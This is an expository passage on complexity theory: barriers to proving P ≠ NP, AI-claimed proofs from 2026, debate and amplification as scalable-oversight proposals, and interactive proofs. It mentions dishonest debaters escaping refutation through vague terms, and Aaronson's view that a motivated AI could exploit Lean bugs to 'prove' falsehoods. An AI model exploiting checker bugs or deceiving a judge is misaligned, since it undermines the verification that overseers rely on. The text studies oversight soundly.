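An oracle also leaves out information that an algorithm might use. A program can only find out whether B contains a string of length 100 by querying one string after another, whereas a program testing whether a formula is satisfiable can read the formula, simplify it and look for patterns. The oracle separations show that blind search is slow, which few people doubted. They are much more useful as a guide to which methods of proof will fail.

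### Natural proofs and algebrization

Another way to prove P ≠ NP would be to show that SAT has no circuits of polynomial size, since everything in P has them. In the 1980s theorists had some success with restricted circuits, including the bounds of Yao and Håstad, and they hoped to extend the methods to general ones. Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich explained in 1994 why this was unlikely to work. They noticed that the known proofs all relied, openly or implicitly, on a property of functions that meets three conditions:

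- No function with small circuits has the property.
- A substantial share of all functions have it.
- Given the full table of a function's values, with 2^n entries for inputs of n bits, a program can test for the property in time polynomial in the size of the table.

Razborov and Rudich called such arguments *natural proofs*. A test like this would break pseudorandom functions, which small circuits compute from a short secret key and whose tables are supposed to look random to anyone without the key. The test would tell the two kinds of table apart, because a truly random table often has the property, while the table of a pseudorandom function never does, since its circuit is small. So if strong enough pseudorandom functions exist, no natural proof can show that SAT needs large circuits. Cryptographers can build suitable functions if, for instance, factoring is about as hard as it appears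 to be.

The more firmly researchers believe that some problems are hard enough for cryptography, the less they can expect natural proofs to help them prove hardness. The natural proofs barrier does not apply to the diagonal argument, which singles out one problem and makes no claim about a large share of all functions, but the diagonal argument relativizes.

The proof of IP = PSPACE does not relativize, which for a time made its method look promising. It replaces a Boolean formula with a polynomial that has the same values when the variables are 0 and 1, and then evaluates the polynomial at other numbers as well. For instance, "exactly one of x and y is true" becomes

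x + y − 2xy.

At x = 3 and y = 5, this gives 8 − 30 = −22, which leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 7. The original formula has no value there, and extra values like this one help catch a lying prover.

Aaronson and Avi Wigderson tested this method in 2008 with a stronger kind of oracle. A machine can query both the oracle and a low-degree polynomial that extends it to other numbers, as in the example above. The proof of IP = PSPACE still works after this change, or *algebrizes*. But they found oracles and extensions that rule out any algebrizing proof of P = NP, and others that rule out any such proof of P ≠ NP. So replacing formulas with polynomials in this way is not enough to settle P versus NP either.

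None of the barriers shows that P ≠ NP is unprovable. In 2010 Ryan Williams used an argument that avoids all three to prove that some problems in NEXP have no polynomial-size circuits of a certain restricted type. But NEXP is far larger than NP. In Quanta Magazine's *Complexity Theory’s 50-Year Journey to the Limits of Knowledge* (2023), Sipser said there is "no road map" to a proof of P ≠ NP.

### What researchers expect

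William Gasarch, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, has polled researchers three times on whether P equals NP. In 2002, 61 of 100 respondents thought P ≠ NP, 9 thought P = NP, and 22 offered no opinion. The share who thought P ≠ NP rose to 83 percent in 2012 and 88 percent in 2019. Among the respondents Gasarch counted as experts in 2019, the share was 99 percent.

The respondents chose to take part, so the percentages may not represent the field's views. No theorem published between 2002 and 2019 explains the rise. The main evidence for P ≠ NP is that people have looked for fast algorithms for thousands of NP-complete problems, for both practical and theoretical reasons, and found none. This is decent evidence, but it covers only the algorithms people have thought of so far.

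Since the last poll, this kind of evidence has apparently failed for a stronger conjecture. The *Exponential Time Hypothesis* holds that SAT with three options per clause takes at least 2^(δn) steps on formulas with n variables, for some fixed δ > 0. It implies P ≠ NP, and hundreds of papers use it as a premise. On 26 October 2026, the AI company OpenAI announced that one of its models had refuted it. According to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*, the refutation is an algorithm that counts the satisfying assignments of such formulas exactly, in subexponential time and polynomial memory. The News International's *AI models challenge one of Computer Science's biggest assumptions* reports that OpenAI's rival Anthropic has also announced a refutation.

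Subexponential time can still be far more than polynomial. For example, 2^(n/log n) grows more slowly than 2^(δn) for every δ > 0, but it is about 2^100 for n = 1,000. So a refutation of the hypothesis is compatible with P ≠ NP and doesn't change any known relation between the classes in the chain. It should make people somewhat less confident in arguments that rely on nobody having found a faster algorithm, though Williams had doubted the hypothesis for years.

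A computer has checked OpenAI's refutation in Lean, a language for writing proofs that software can verify step by step. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* notes that the Lean version proves a slightly weaker time bound than the paper, but that this bound still refutes the hypothesis. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who helped formulate the hypothesis, are organising an independent review with Williams. All three warned against treating their involvement as certification, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*.

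### Claimed separations in late 2026

OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts on 6 October 2026 and said they solved 372 major open problems. Fortnow wrote the next day, in *Open No More*, that nobody had fully verified the proofs and that none of them brought a solution to P versus NP any closer. The manuscript most relevant to the chain contains a claimed proof that a machine with memory proportional to log n can decide no more problems with coin tossing than without it. If correct, the proof would show that two classes inside P are equal, so it would not separate any classes.

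The strongest claim of a separation concerns algebra. For a table of numbers with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the *permanent* is ad + bc. Larger tables have analogous formulas with many more terms. If each row stands for a person, each column for a job, and each entry is 1 if the job suits the person and 0 if not, the permanent is the number of ways to fill all the jobs, which answers the job-matching question from the previous section. Circuits that only add and multiply can compute the determinant of an n by n table in polynomially many steps. In 1979 Valiant conjectured that they cannot do the same for the permanent. This conjecture is written VP ≠ VNP, where VP and VNP are algebraic counterparts of P and NP.

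Anthropic and OpenAI both published proofs on 23 November 2026 that circuits for the permanent need more than polynomially many steps. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives the two lower bounds. Anthropic's is exp(Ω((log n)^(4/3))), which is n raised to the power (log n)^(1/3), up to a constant factor in the exponent. OpenAI's is slightly weaker, with 5/4 in place of 4/3. Both bounds eventually exceed every polynomial because the exponent of n grows without limit, though it grows slowly. The best known circuits for the permanent need about 2^n steps.

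Aaronson says theorists have regarded this conjecture as a "warmup" for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s. It does not imply P ≠ NP, because ordinary programs can do more than add and multiply. They can also read individual bits of a number and use them to choose the next step, and a lower bound for algebraic circuits does not rule out a fast program that does this.

Anthropic's proof has passed three independently written proof checkers, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026). But NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that, according to Anthropic's own documentation, no human mathematician has checked it. A program can check a Lean proof much as it checks a certificate for a problem in NP, but somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the paper claims.

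The checker can also have faults. Aaronson points out in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that past bugs in Lean have allowed proofs of 0 = 1, and he thinks a motivated AI could exploit such bugs. So far, though, mathematicians have retracted several AI results that lacked Lean proofs and none that had them.

On 24 November, OpenAI claimed another lower bound, that multiplying two n by n tables of numbers takes at least about n^2.25 steps, up to smaller factors, in the same algebraic setting. The company had published a matching algorithm in October. Gasarch writes in Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) that he had thought 2.25 might be the right exponent, but it never occurred to him that anyone would prove it. Aaronson writes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that he had not expected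 any lower bound above n^2 to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP. If experts misjudged how hard these proofs would be to find, they may also be wrong that a proof of P ≠ NP is far out of reach.

P versus NP was still open in late November 2026. Basu and Sabin asked what would happen "if" an AI solved it in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (28 November 2026). Outsiders cannot check a secret proof that they know only through rumour.

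## Debate before a polynomial-time judge

The main theorem about debate describes which questions a weak judge can settle with the help of two stronger debaters. The proof doesn't assume any of the unproved separations between these classes, and it takes only a few lines once we know that TQBF is complete for PSPACE.

Irving and colleagues propose a zero-sum game in which two debaters see a question and each state an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a human judge decides which of them said the most true and useful things. Suppose the question is where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped here would pick Bob. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each statement reverses the verdict, so the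 debate should end only when a debater gives up trying to change the judge's mind. The proposal depends on the empirical claim that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

To prove results about debate, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm H, which reads the question and the statements and outputs one bit. They give the debaters unlimited computing power. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) traces this combination of a limited judge and unlimited debaters to the alternating machines of 1981, and also mentions a model by Feige and Kilian (1997) in which competing provers communicate privately with the judge. Irving and colleagues' contribution was to treat the game as a way to train AI systems.

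### One quantifier for each statement

In the yes-or-no version, Alice tries to make the judge H output 1 and Bob tries to make it output 0. Irving and colleagues match the number of statements in the debate to a complexity class and a machine learning method.

| Statements | Question the game answers | Class | Method of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | H(q) | P | Supervised learning |
| 1 | ∃x H(q, x) | NP | Reinforcement learning |
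| 2 | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ_2P | Games with two rounds |
| n, fixed | ∃x_1 ∀x_2 ... H(q, x_1, ..., x_n) | Σ_nP | Games with n rounds |
| Polynomially many | ∃x_1 ∀x_2 ... H(q, x_1, ...) | PSPACE | Games of variable length |

With no statements from the debaters, the judge H answers the question without help. In supervised learning, a model learns to copy a person's labels, so even a perfect copy can answer only questions the person could have answered. The model may do slightly better by averaging out the person's random mistakes.

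In a debate with one statement, Alice offers a string x and H checks it. Similarly, in reinforcement learning, a model tries answers and the trainer rewards the good ones. A strong enough model can find certificates that H could never have found, but H must be able to recognise them.

With two statements, Bob can point out a flaw in x that H would have missed. Two statements are enough to settle the vacation question if the judge can compare any two destinations. Alice wins only by naming the best one, since Bob could answer any other choice with a better one. This works for any number of destinations because Alice and Bob search the list, and the judge only has to compare their two choices.

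### Optimal debate decides every problem in PSPACE

**Theorem.** For every problem L in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge H such that optimal play in a debate with polynomially many statements gives the right answer to every instance of L.

To prove it, we turn the question into a quantified formula and let the debaters fill in the variables.

1. Since TQBF is complete for PSPACE, a polynomial-time reduction turns each question q into a quantified formula that is true exactly when q is in L. We can add unused variables so that the quantifiers alternate and start with "there exists".
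2. Alice and Bob go through the variables from left to right. Alice chooses a value for each "there exists" variable and Bob for each "for all" variable.
3. H repeats the reduction, substitutes the values, and evaluates the formula. Alice wins if it comes out true.

If the quantified formula is true, Alice can always choose a value that keeps it true whatever Bob does, and if it is false, Bob can likewise keep it false. So Alice wins under optimal play exactly when q is in L.

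The formula ∃x ∀y ∃z (x or y) and (not y or z) and (y or not z) is true, as shown in the PSPACE section. In a debate over it, Alice sets x = 1, Bob sets y = 0, and Alice sets z = 0. H checks the three clauses and declares Alice the winner. If Bob had set y = 1, Alice would have set z = 1 and won as well.

Debate before such a judge cannot decide problems outside PSPACE, because it is one of the polynomial-length games described earlier. So debate in this model decides exactly the problems in PSPACE. The judge in the theorem depends on L but not on q, and both debaters know the judge.

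### A debate about how many primes there are below 16

Suppose Alice claims there are seven primes below 16. There are actually six: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. In Irving and colleagues' protocol, she splits the range in half and gives a count for each half. The judge checks that the two counts add up to the one in dispute, and Bob picks the half whose count he thinks is wrong. They repeat this on that half, and so on. In the table, [8, 16) means the numbers from 8 to 15.

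| Alice's counts | True counts | Bob challenges |
|---|---|---|
| [0, 8): 4 and [8, 16): 3 | 4 and 2 | [8, 16) |
| [8, 12): 1 and [12, 16): 2 | 1 and 1 | [12, 16) |
| [12, 14): 1 and [14, 16): 1 | 1 and 0 | [14, 16) |
| 14: 0 and 15: 1 | 0 and 0 | 15 |

Alice is now committed to the claim that 15 is prime. The judge finds that 15 = 3 × 5, and Bob wins.

Wherever Alice had put her extra prime, Bob would always have had a false count to challenge, because if two counts add up to a false total, at least one of them is false. If Alice had started with the true total of six and kept giving true counts, every challenge would have ended at a number she was right about.

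For numbers of up to 100 bits, the debate takes 100 rounds, and the judge does 100 additions and one primality test. A judge working alone would need roughly 2^50 steps to count the primes in that range by the best method that Irving and colleagues cite.

The same kind of halving settles disputes about a simulation. Alice gives the state at the midpoint, and Bob picks a half. But this works only if each step has one correct outcome. Suppose the simulated process includes 1,000 fair coin tosses and Alice reports that all of them came up heads. Each toss is plausible on its own, so Bob has no single step to challenge, even though the whole run has probability 2^(-1000). In theory, the random choices can be made part of the question, which gives every step one correct outcome again. Irving and colleagues doubt that realistic debaters could learn to play this game, especially if the process is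 chaotic, and they leave a better protocol as an open problem.

### Being right at the optimum and being verified

Suppose Bob plays badly. Alice again claims seven primes below 16 and gives 4 and 3 for the two halves, but Bob challenges [0, 8), where her count is correct. Alice splits it into 2 and 2, then splits [4, 8) into 1 and 1, and finally defends the claim that 7 is prime. The judge accepts a false total, even though it has checked every addition and tested the last number correctly.

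This could not happen with a certificate, which proves its claim no matter who sends it. If the judge of a debate declares Alice the winner, we know only that Bob did not beat her. To conclude that her claim is true, we must also assume that Bob would have beaten her if it were false. If Bob wins, we can conclude that her claim is false only by assuming that Alice would have won if it were true. A single transcript is good evidence about an exponentially large tree of arguments only if both players chose well at every turn.

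In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, Hubinger (2020) says that a training proposal *accesses* a complexity class if, for every problem in the class, the human has a polynomial-time strategy under which every optimally trained model gives only correct answers. He notes that this does not mean the human could verify those answers. The human could trust them if they knew the model was optimal, but they would first have to establish that it was.

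The distinction matters even more after training. Irving and colleagues suggest using the trained model without running a debate, because its opening answer should already be the one it could defend. Users would then see no objections or replies. To believe the answer, they would have to assume that training had made the model a good enough debater and that honest answers win among good debaters.

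A reader of Hubinger's post objected that no physical machine can play optimally. The reader argued that we can't build machines that solve problems outside P, but the proposals would solve such problems at their optimum, and the arguments for their safety assume that optimum, so those arguments don't apply to any system we could build. As another reader pointed out, this objection assumes that P ≠ PSPACE. It also concerns the worst case, since a real machine can play perfectly on small or easy instances. But its main point is correct. Hubinger agreed that arguments about optimal models don't necessarily apply to real ones, and said researchers need guarantees that also hold away from the optimum. Irving and colleagues had already said that only approximately optimal play matters in practice. They hoped that near-optimal debaters would miss some arguments without deliberately misleading the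 judge, but called this hope "far from a solid argument".

Training can fail even when a good strategy exists. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) construct cases in which debaters who play against each other never learn the right answers, while debaters who cooperate learn them after a constant number of mistakes. The debaters do not know the judge's rule and have to infer it from verdicts on a series of questions. One debater has a winning strategy whenever it defends the right answer, and the debaters could work out that strategy if they knew the judge's rule, as they do in the 2018 theorem.

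### When a debater has to defend its own answer

In the theorem, Alice always argues for yes, and if the right answer is no, the judge learns this when she loses. But a system that answers questions should be able to choose an answer and defend it. In the version Lechner and colleagues describe, a Proposer picks yes or no and a Responder argues for the opposite. The Proposer should be able to force a win exactly when its answer is right.

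If the Proposer goes first and the number of statements is fixed at k, this game handles exactly the problems in Σ_kP ∩ Π_kP, which may be a smaller class than Σ_kP.

- Suppose the game works for a problem S. The right answer is yes exactly when a Proposer who says yes can force a win, which is a condition with k alternating quantifiers starting with ∃. So S is in Σ_kP. The right answer is no exactly when a Proposer who says no can force a win. So the problem with its answers swapped is also in Σ_kP, which means that S is in Π_kP.
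- Conversely, if S is in both classes, there is one polynomial-time check for yes answers and another for no answers. The judge uses the check that matches the Proposer's answer.

For k = 1, this gives NP ∩ coNP. If the question is whether a number such as 91 has a divisor from 2 to 6, the Proposer can prove a yes by sending a divisor and a no by sending the prime factorisation. But when a formula is unsatisfiable, the Proposer may have no single statement that proves it.

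With k + 1 statements instead of k, a Proposer can defend either answer to any problem in Σ_kP, because the problem is also in Σ_(k+1)P ∩ Π_(k+1)P. For example, a Proposer who says that a formula has no shorter equivalent can begin with an empty statement. The Responder then offers a shorter formula, and the Proposer names an assignment on which the two formulas differ. When the number of statements may grow polynomially, a Proposer can defend either answer to any problem in PSPACE, because swapping the yes and no answers gives another problem in PSPACE.

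### Amplification

Irving and colleagues came up with debate while trying to understand another proposal, called *amplification*. Unlike debate, amplification has no opposing side. A person who cannot answer a question breaks it into subquestions, an AI system answers those, and the person combines the results. The system then trains on the combined answer, and in later rounds it answers harder questions and subquestions.

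Irving and colleagues model debate as a game of polynomial length and amplification as recursion of polynomial depth. Both give PSPACE, because a machine can reuse the same memory for each subquestion in turn.

The person still has to contribute more in amplification than in debate. To find the best of a million vacation destinations, a debate needs two statements if the judge can compare pairs. Amplification has to split the list into halves, find the best destination in each, and compare the winners, which takes about 20 levels of recursion. The person in amplification must also think of useful subquestions, while in debate a superhuman opponent looks for the weak point. Irving and colleagues note that this disadvantage disappears if a second AI system, trained as an opponent, asks the subquestions.

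### Hubinger's ranking and its correction

Hubinger applied the same analysis to several proposals. He modelled the human as a polynomial-time algorithm that can consult the AI system, and asked which complexity classes each proposal accesses. His first list put both debate and amplification in PSPACE. Within days he published a correction, *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, which moved amplification and two related proposals up to EXP.

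HCH stands for "humans consulting HCH", an imaginary tree of people, each of whom can pass subquestions to more people like themselves. It describes what an amplified system would compute if training were perfect. In *weak* HCH, every question and answer must be short enough for a person to read in polynomial time. In *strong* HCH, a message may contain pointers to texts of any length, and the person looks up only the parts that matter.

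In Hubinger's first proof for weak HCH, the person simulated a machine. Each question contained the machine's configuration. The person worked out one step and passed the next configuration on as a new question. Since the configuration had to fit in a question, the machine could use only polynomial memory.

A commenter on the first post saw that the questions could be much smaller. The person can ask what cell k contains at step t, and whether the head is there, instead of describing the whole machine. The answer depends on a few cells near k at step t − 1, so the person asks about those and applies the machine's rules. At step 0 the person reads the answer off the input. A run of 2^100 steps can use up to 2^100 cells, but k and t have at most 101 binary digits each. Weak HCH can therefore decide any problem in EXP. Each subquestion is about one entry in an exponentially large version of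 the table from the Cook–Levin theorem, which nobody ever writes down.

Irving and colleagues assumed recursion of polynomial depth, whereas the commenter's chain of subquestions is 2^100 levels deep, so the correction does not contradict their analysis. Similarly, alternating machines reach PSPACE in polynomial time, but EXP in polynomial memory with unlimited time. Weak HCH also cannot go beyond EXP if every chain of subquestions ends, because each question has length at most p(n) for a fixed polynomial p. There are only exponentially many such questions, and an exponential-time algorithm can tabulate the answers to all of them.

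The corrected list is as follows, with R standing for the class of all problems that some algorithm can decide, however slowly.

| Class | Proposals |
|---|---|
| P | Imitation learning |
| PSPACE | Debate |
| EXP | Amplification with weak HCH, approval-based amplification, recursive reward modelling, market making |
| NEXP | Debate with cross-examination |
| R | Amplification with strong HCH, market making with pointers |

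In *approval-based amplification*, the person scores the system's answers instead of supplying answers for it to copy. *Recursive reward modelling* trains a second model to predict the scores that a person with AI help would give. In *market making*, one model predicts what the person will conclude, and another looks for arguments that would change the prediction.

Hubinger's results are lower bounds, so some proposals may reach larger complexity classes than the table shows. Nobody has proved that PSPACE, EXP and NEXP are different, so the order of the three middle rows is partly conjecture.

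The table does not rank the proposals by safety. The proof for weak HCH needs a model that is right about exponentially many subquestions. If the model is wrong about one cell at step 1,000, it may be wrong about everything that follows, and amplification in its basic form has no opponent with a reason to look for the error. One commenter found these proofs less convincing than the one for debate because they work by simulating Turing machines, and nobody expects to use the proposals that way. The debate proof works by narrowing a disagreement to something the judge can check, which is also how people hope real debates will work.

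### Cross-examination and NEXP

The NEXP entry comes from experiments with people. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates that a team at OpenAI ran in 2019 on tricky physics questions, such as what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with an air bubble in it melts. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. Dishonest debaters often avoided refutation by using vague terms and later claiming whichever meaning suited them.

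To stop this, the team let a debater *cross-examine* the opponent by questioning separate copies of it that could not communicate. Each copy is in the state the opponent was in when it made the disputed statement, so it does not know what was said later. The debater can quote the copies' answers to the judge. A dishonest opponent must either settle every detail in advance, which leaves a flaw for the honest debater to find, or risk giving inconsistent answers.

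A small experiment by Irving and colleagues had already shown how much such a commitment can matter. Two programs argued about which digit a hidden image showed, revealing six pixels in total to a judge. From six random pixels, the judge could identify the digit 59.4 percent of the time. The honest program won 88.9 percent of the games when the liar had to name its false digit at the start, but 74.4 percent when the liar made no such commitment and won if the judge guessed any wrong digit.

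To see why cross-examination reaches NEXP, take a problem whose yes answers have certificates of exponential length. Such a certificate is too long for either debater to read aloud, but Alice can claim to have one. Let T be the full table, with exponentially many rows and columns, of a run in which the verifier accepts that certificate.

1. Bob names one place in T where he thinks Alice's table breaks the verifier's rules. The row and column numbers have polynomial length.
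2. For an ordinary step of the run, the rules tie one entry to three entries in the row above. Bob puts one question to each of four copies of Alice, asking for a single entry.
3. The judge checks whether the four answers fit the rules. Similar checks compare the first row with the question and make sure that the last row contains the accepting state.

If the right answer is yes, the copies can all answer from the same correct table, and Bob has nothing to challenge. If it is no, every table Alice could have in mind breaks a rule somewhere. A single Alice who heard all four questions could invent four entries that fit together, but separate copies cannot, because each hears only one position and so must give the same entry whichever rule Bob is testing.

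In this proof Bob must know which table the copies will describe. If Alice chose a table at random from a large collection, each with its flaw in a different place, Bob might have to search an exponentially large table to find the flaw. So this result again describes behavior at the optimum.

### How many bits must the judge read?

Even a polynomial-time judge may have a lot to read, but Irving and colleagues noticed that someone who can follow only three consecutive statements of a long debate can still, in theory, settle every problem in PSPACE. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) ask how little a judge needs to read. They define the *debate query complexity* of a yes-or-no function f on n bits as the smallest number of bits that a judge must read, from the input and the transcript together, to reach the right verdict when the honest debater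 plays well. The judge can choose each bit after seeing the earlier ones. The debaters' effort and the length of the transcript don't count.

**Theorem.** The functions with debate query complexity O(log n) are exactly those in PSPACE/poly.

Here O(log n) means at most a constant times log n, with logarithms to base 2. PSPACE/poly contains the problems that a machine can solve using polynomial memory and a polynomial-length advice string that depends only on n. The theorem needs advice because the definition of query complexity treats each input length separately.

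Suppose first that f is in PSPACE/poly. The 2018 theorem, adapted to allow advice, implies that some polynomial-length debate decides f with a circuit of m gates as the judge, where m is polynomial in n. Instead of running this circuit, the new judge makes the debaters argue about it.

1. Alice and Bob hold the original debate.
2. Alice writes down the value of every gate in the old judge's circuit, claiming that the output is 1.
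3. Bob names one gate. He chooses a gate whose value does not follow from its two inputs, or the output gate if Alice wrote a 0 there.
4. The new judge reads the number of the gate, which takes log m bits, then Alice's value for that gate and its two inputs. Some gates take their inputs from the question or the original debate, and the judge reads those bits directly. Bob wins if the value is wrong, or if he named the output gate and its value is 0. Otherwise Alice wins.

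If the old judge would have decided for Alice, she writes the true values and Bob cannot win. If the old judge would have decided for Bob, Alice must either write a 0 at the output or make a mistake. At her first mistake, counting from the inputs, the value she wrote does not follow from the values before it, and Bob can name that gate. The new judge reads at most log m + 3 bits, which is at most c log n + 3 because m is at most n^c for some fixed c and all large enough n.

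Repeating the trick on the new judge does not help, because a judge who reads log m + 3 bits one after another can take 8m paths, and in the worst case a circuit for it would be larger than the original.

For the other direction, suppose a judge reads at most c log n bits. The judge's next step depends only on the bits already read, so a table with about n^c entries describes everything the judge could do. We give this table to a polynomial-time judge as advice. The table mentions at most n^c places in the transcript. The debaters may write far more, but quantifying over a bit the judge never reads doesn't change whether the claim is true, so we can delete those bits. This leaves a debate of polynomial length before a polynomial-time judge with advice. A machine with polynomial memory and the same advice can decide who wins, so f is in PSPACE/poly.

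### Is the number really about 20?

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' theorems do not support their general conclusion that, for an input of a million bits, verification takes "only around 20 queries" whatever the complexity of the problem.

Twenty bits is close to the minimum. A judge who reads at most r bits, choosing each based on the earlier ones, has at most 2^r − 1 different positions it could read. If the answer depends on all million input bits, the judge must be able to read any of them, so r must be at least 20. Tossing coins would save the judge at most a few reads.

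The upper bound is log m + 3, which depends on the size of the old judge's circuit.

| Gates in the judge's circuit | Bits read when n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|
| m = n | 23 |
| m = n^2 | 43 |
| m = n^3 | 63 |

Some easy problems can be judged with close to 20 reads. To show that a million bits contain an odd number of 1s, Alice can write down after each bit whether the count so far is odd or even, and Bob can point to a mistake. This corresponds to a circuit with about n gates, so 23 reads are enough. But a circuit with n^2 gates is still a reasonable size for a judge, and the proved bound is then 43 reads.

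A counting argument shows that no protocol can bring every problem down to 20 reads. A judge who reads at most 44 bits can behave in fewer than 2^(2^50) essentially different ways, and each way decides only one function. There are 2^(2^50) functions of 50 bits, so some functions need more than 44 reads even though they ignore all but 50 of the million input bits. The same argument shows that for every constant c, PSPACE contains a problem that needs more than c log n reads once n is large. The problem is in PSPACE because a machine with polynomial memory can find the first function that no such judge can decide, and then compute it.

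Proving that problems in P or NP need many reads is much harder. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that if a problem in NP needs at least log n + 6 reads, it needs circuits with at least 8n gates. The best lower bound they cite for an explicit problem is about 5n. So no one can currently rule out that a judge needs at most 26 reads for any problem in NP with a million-bit input.

Forty-three bits is very little to read, and the number grows only logarithmically, but this reduces only the judge's work. With m = n^2, Alice has to write down 10^12 gate values, and Bob has to find a false one among them. They also have to play the original debate well, which may require solving a PSPACE-complete problem. Both must know every gate of the judge's circuit, and nobody has such a circuit for a human judge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how many queries a judge needs when the debaters cannot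 see how the judge works.

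## One untrusted prover and a judge who tosses coins

The judge of a debate depends on an opponent to find the errors. A judge who tosses coins can sometimes manage without one.

An *interactive proof* is a conversation between a polynomial-time judge and one prover with unlimited computing power. Both see the input x. The judge tosses coins that the prover can't see, asks questions that may depend on them, and finally accepts or rejects. Chang, Chor and colleagues (1992), in *The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False*, give the usual conditions for a problem L:

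- Completeness: if x is in L, some prover makes the judge accept with probability greater than 2/3.
- Soundness: if x is not in L, every prover makes the judge accept with probability less than 1/3.

*IP* is the class of problems that have interactive proofs. As with BPP, repetition makes both error probabilities tiny. The probabilities in these conditions come only from the judge's coin tosses, so soundness doesn't depend on the prover's skill or honesty.

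### Why the judge needs coins

Without coins, the judge gains nothing over NP by asking questions. Its first question depends only on x, its second only on x and the first answer, and so on. The prover can therefore work out the whole conversation in advance and send it as a single string. That string is an NP certificate, because the judge can check that it would have asked each of these questions and accepted at the end.

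If the judge can toss coins, a prover can convince the judge that two networks differ in more than the names of their points. Nobody knows a short certificate for this in general. The judge picks one of the two networks by tossing a coin, shuffles the names of its points, shows the prover the result, and asks which network it came from. The prover can always tell if the networks differ, but if they are the same, the prover has to guess and is right half the time. A false claim therefore survives 20 rounds with probability 2^(-20), about one in a million.

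### The sum-check protocol

Suppose the prover claims that "x or y" has three satisfying assignments. The polynomial

g(x, y) = x + y − xy

has the same values as "x or y" when x and y are 0 or 1, so the claim is that its four values there add up to 3. The judge and the prover do all their arithmetic modulo 17, which means that they keep only the remainder after dividing by 17.

1. The prover sends a polynomial in one variable, X + 1, and claims that it equals g(X, 0) + g(X, 1). The judge substitutes 0 and 1 for X and checks that 1 + 2 = 3.
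2. The judge picks a random number from 0 to 16, say 5. At X = 5 the prover's polynomial is 6, so the prover is now committed to the claim that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 6.
3. The prover sends 5 − 4Y and claims that it equals g(5, Y). The judge checks that 5 + 1 = 6.
4. The judge picks another random number, say 7. At Y = 7 the prover's polynomial is −23, which is 11 modulo 17. The judge works out g(5, 7) = 5 + 7 − 35 = −23, finds that the two agree, and accepts.

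The judge evaluated g once instead of four times. With 100 variables, the judge would still evaluate the polynomial once, after 100 rounds, instead of 2^100 times.

Now suppose the prover claims that the sum is 4. The true polynomial X + 1 would fail the first check, so the prover has to send something else, such as 2X + 1, which gives 1 + 3 = 4. Two different straight lines agree in at most one place modulo 17, and these two agree at X = 0. If the judge picks 0, the prover can tell the truth from then on and win. If the judge picks 5, the prover has to defend a sum of 11 when the true one is 6. It can send 5 + Y, because 5 + 6 = 11, but this agrees with the true polynomial 5 − 4Y only at Y = 0. If the judge then picks Y = 7, the prover's polynomial gives 12, but the judge computes 11 and rejects.

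The prover has two chances of 1/17 each, so a false claim survives with probability at most 2/17, or about 12 percent. In general, with n variables, degree at most d in each, and a prime p in place of 17, the bound is nd/p. The judge has to reject any polynomial whose degree is too high, because a false polynomial of higher degree could agree with the true one at many points. When the protocol is used to count the satisfying assignments of a formula with n variables, the prime should also be larger than 2^n, so that different counts leave different remainders.

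The debate about primes below 16 also split a disputed total into parts, but there Bob chose which part to examine. If the judge had chosen each half by tossing a coin, a liar whose total was off by one could have kept the error in a single half every time. Over 100 rounds, the judge would have followed the error to the end with probability 2^(-100). In the sum-check protocol, a liar cannot confine the error because two different polynomials of low degree disagree almost everywhere. A random number therefore nearly always exposes the lie, without help from an opponent.

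### From sums to all of PSPACE

Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan developed this method in 1989. To apply it to a formula with many clauses, we turn each clause into a polynomial and multiply the polynomials. The sum of the product over all assignments is the number of satisfying assignments. A prover can show that a formula is unsatisfiable by proving that this number is 0, even though nobody knows how to give every unsatisfiable formula a short certificate. By Toda's theorem, a polynomial-time algorithm with access to exact counts can solve every problem in the polynomial hierarchy. The judge can run that algorithm and have the prover prove each count, so IP contains the whole hierarchy.

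Adi Shamir then extended the method to quantified formulas and so to every problem in PSPACE, in a proof published in 1992. "For all y" becomes the product of the two values at y = 0 and y = 1. "There exists y" combines the two values a and b into 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b), which is the polynomial for "or". The difficulty is that products raise the degree. Take

∀y (x or y) and (x or not y).

Both y = 0 and y = 1 give x, so the product is x^2. Each further quantifier can double the degree, and after 100 of them the polynomial may be far too long to send.

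A later simplification of the proof lowers the degree after every quantifier. It can replace x^2 with x because the two have the same values at 0 and 1. The judge must also be able to check this replacement at other numbers. Suppose the prover has claimed that the reduced polynomial has the value 5 at x = 5. The prover sends the unreduced polynomial, X^2, which is 0 at X = 0 and 1 at X = 1. The judge checks that the straight line through these two values, which is X, has the value 5 at X = 5. The judge then picks a new random number, say 7, and the protocol continues with the claim that the unreduced polynomial is 49, or 15 modulo 17, at X = 7. The number of rounds stays polynomial, and with a large enough prime the total probability of error stays small.

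Conversely, every problem in IP is in PSPACE, so **IP = PSPACE**. A machine with polynomial memory can search the possible conversations as it would search the lines of play in a game, except that it averages over the coin tosses on the judge's turns.

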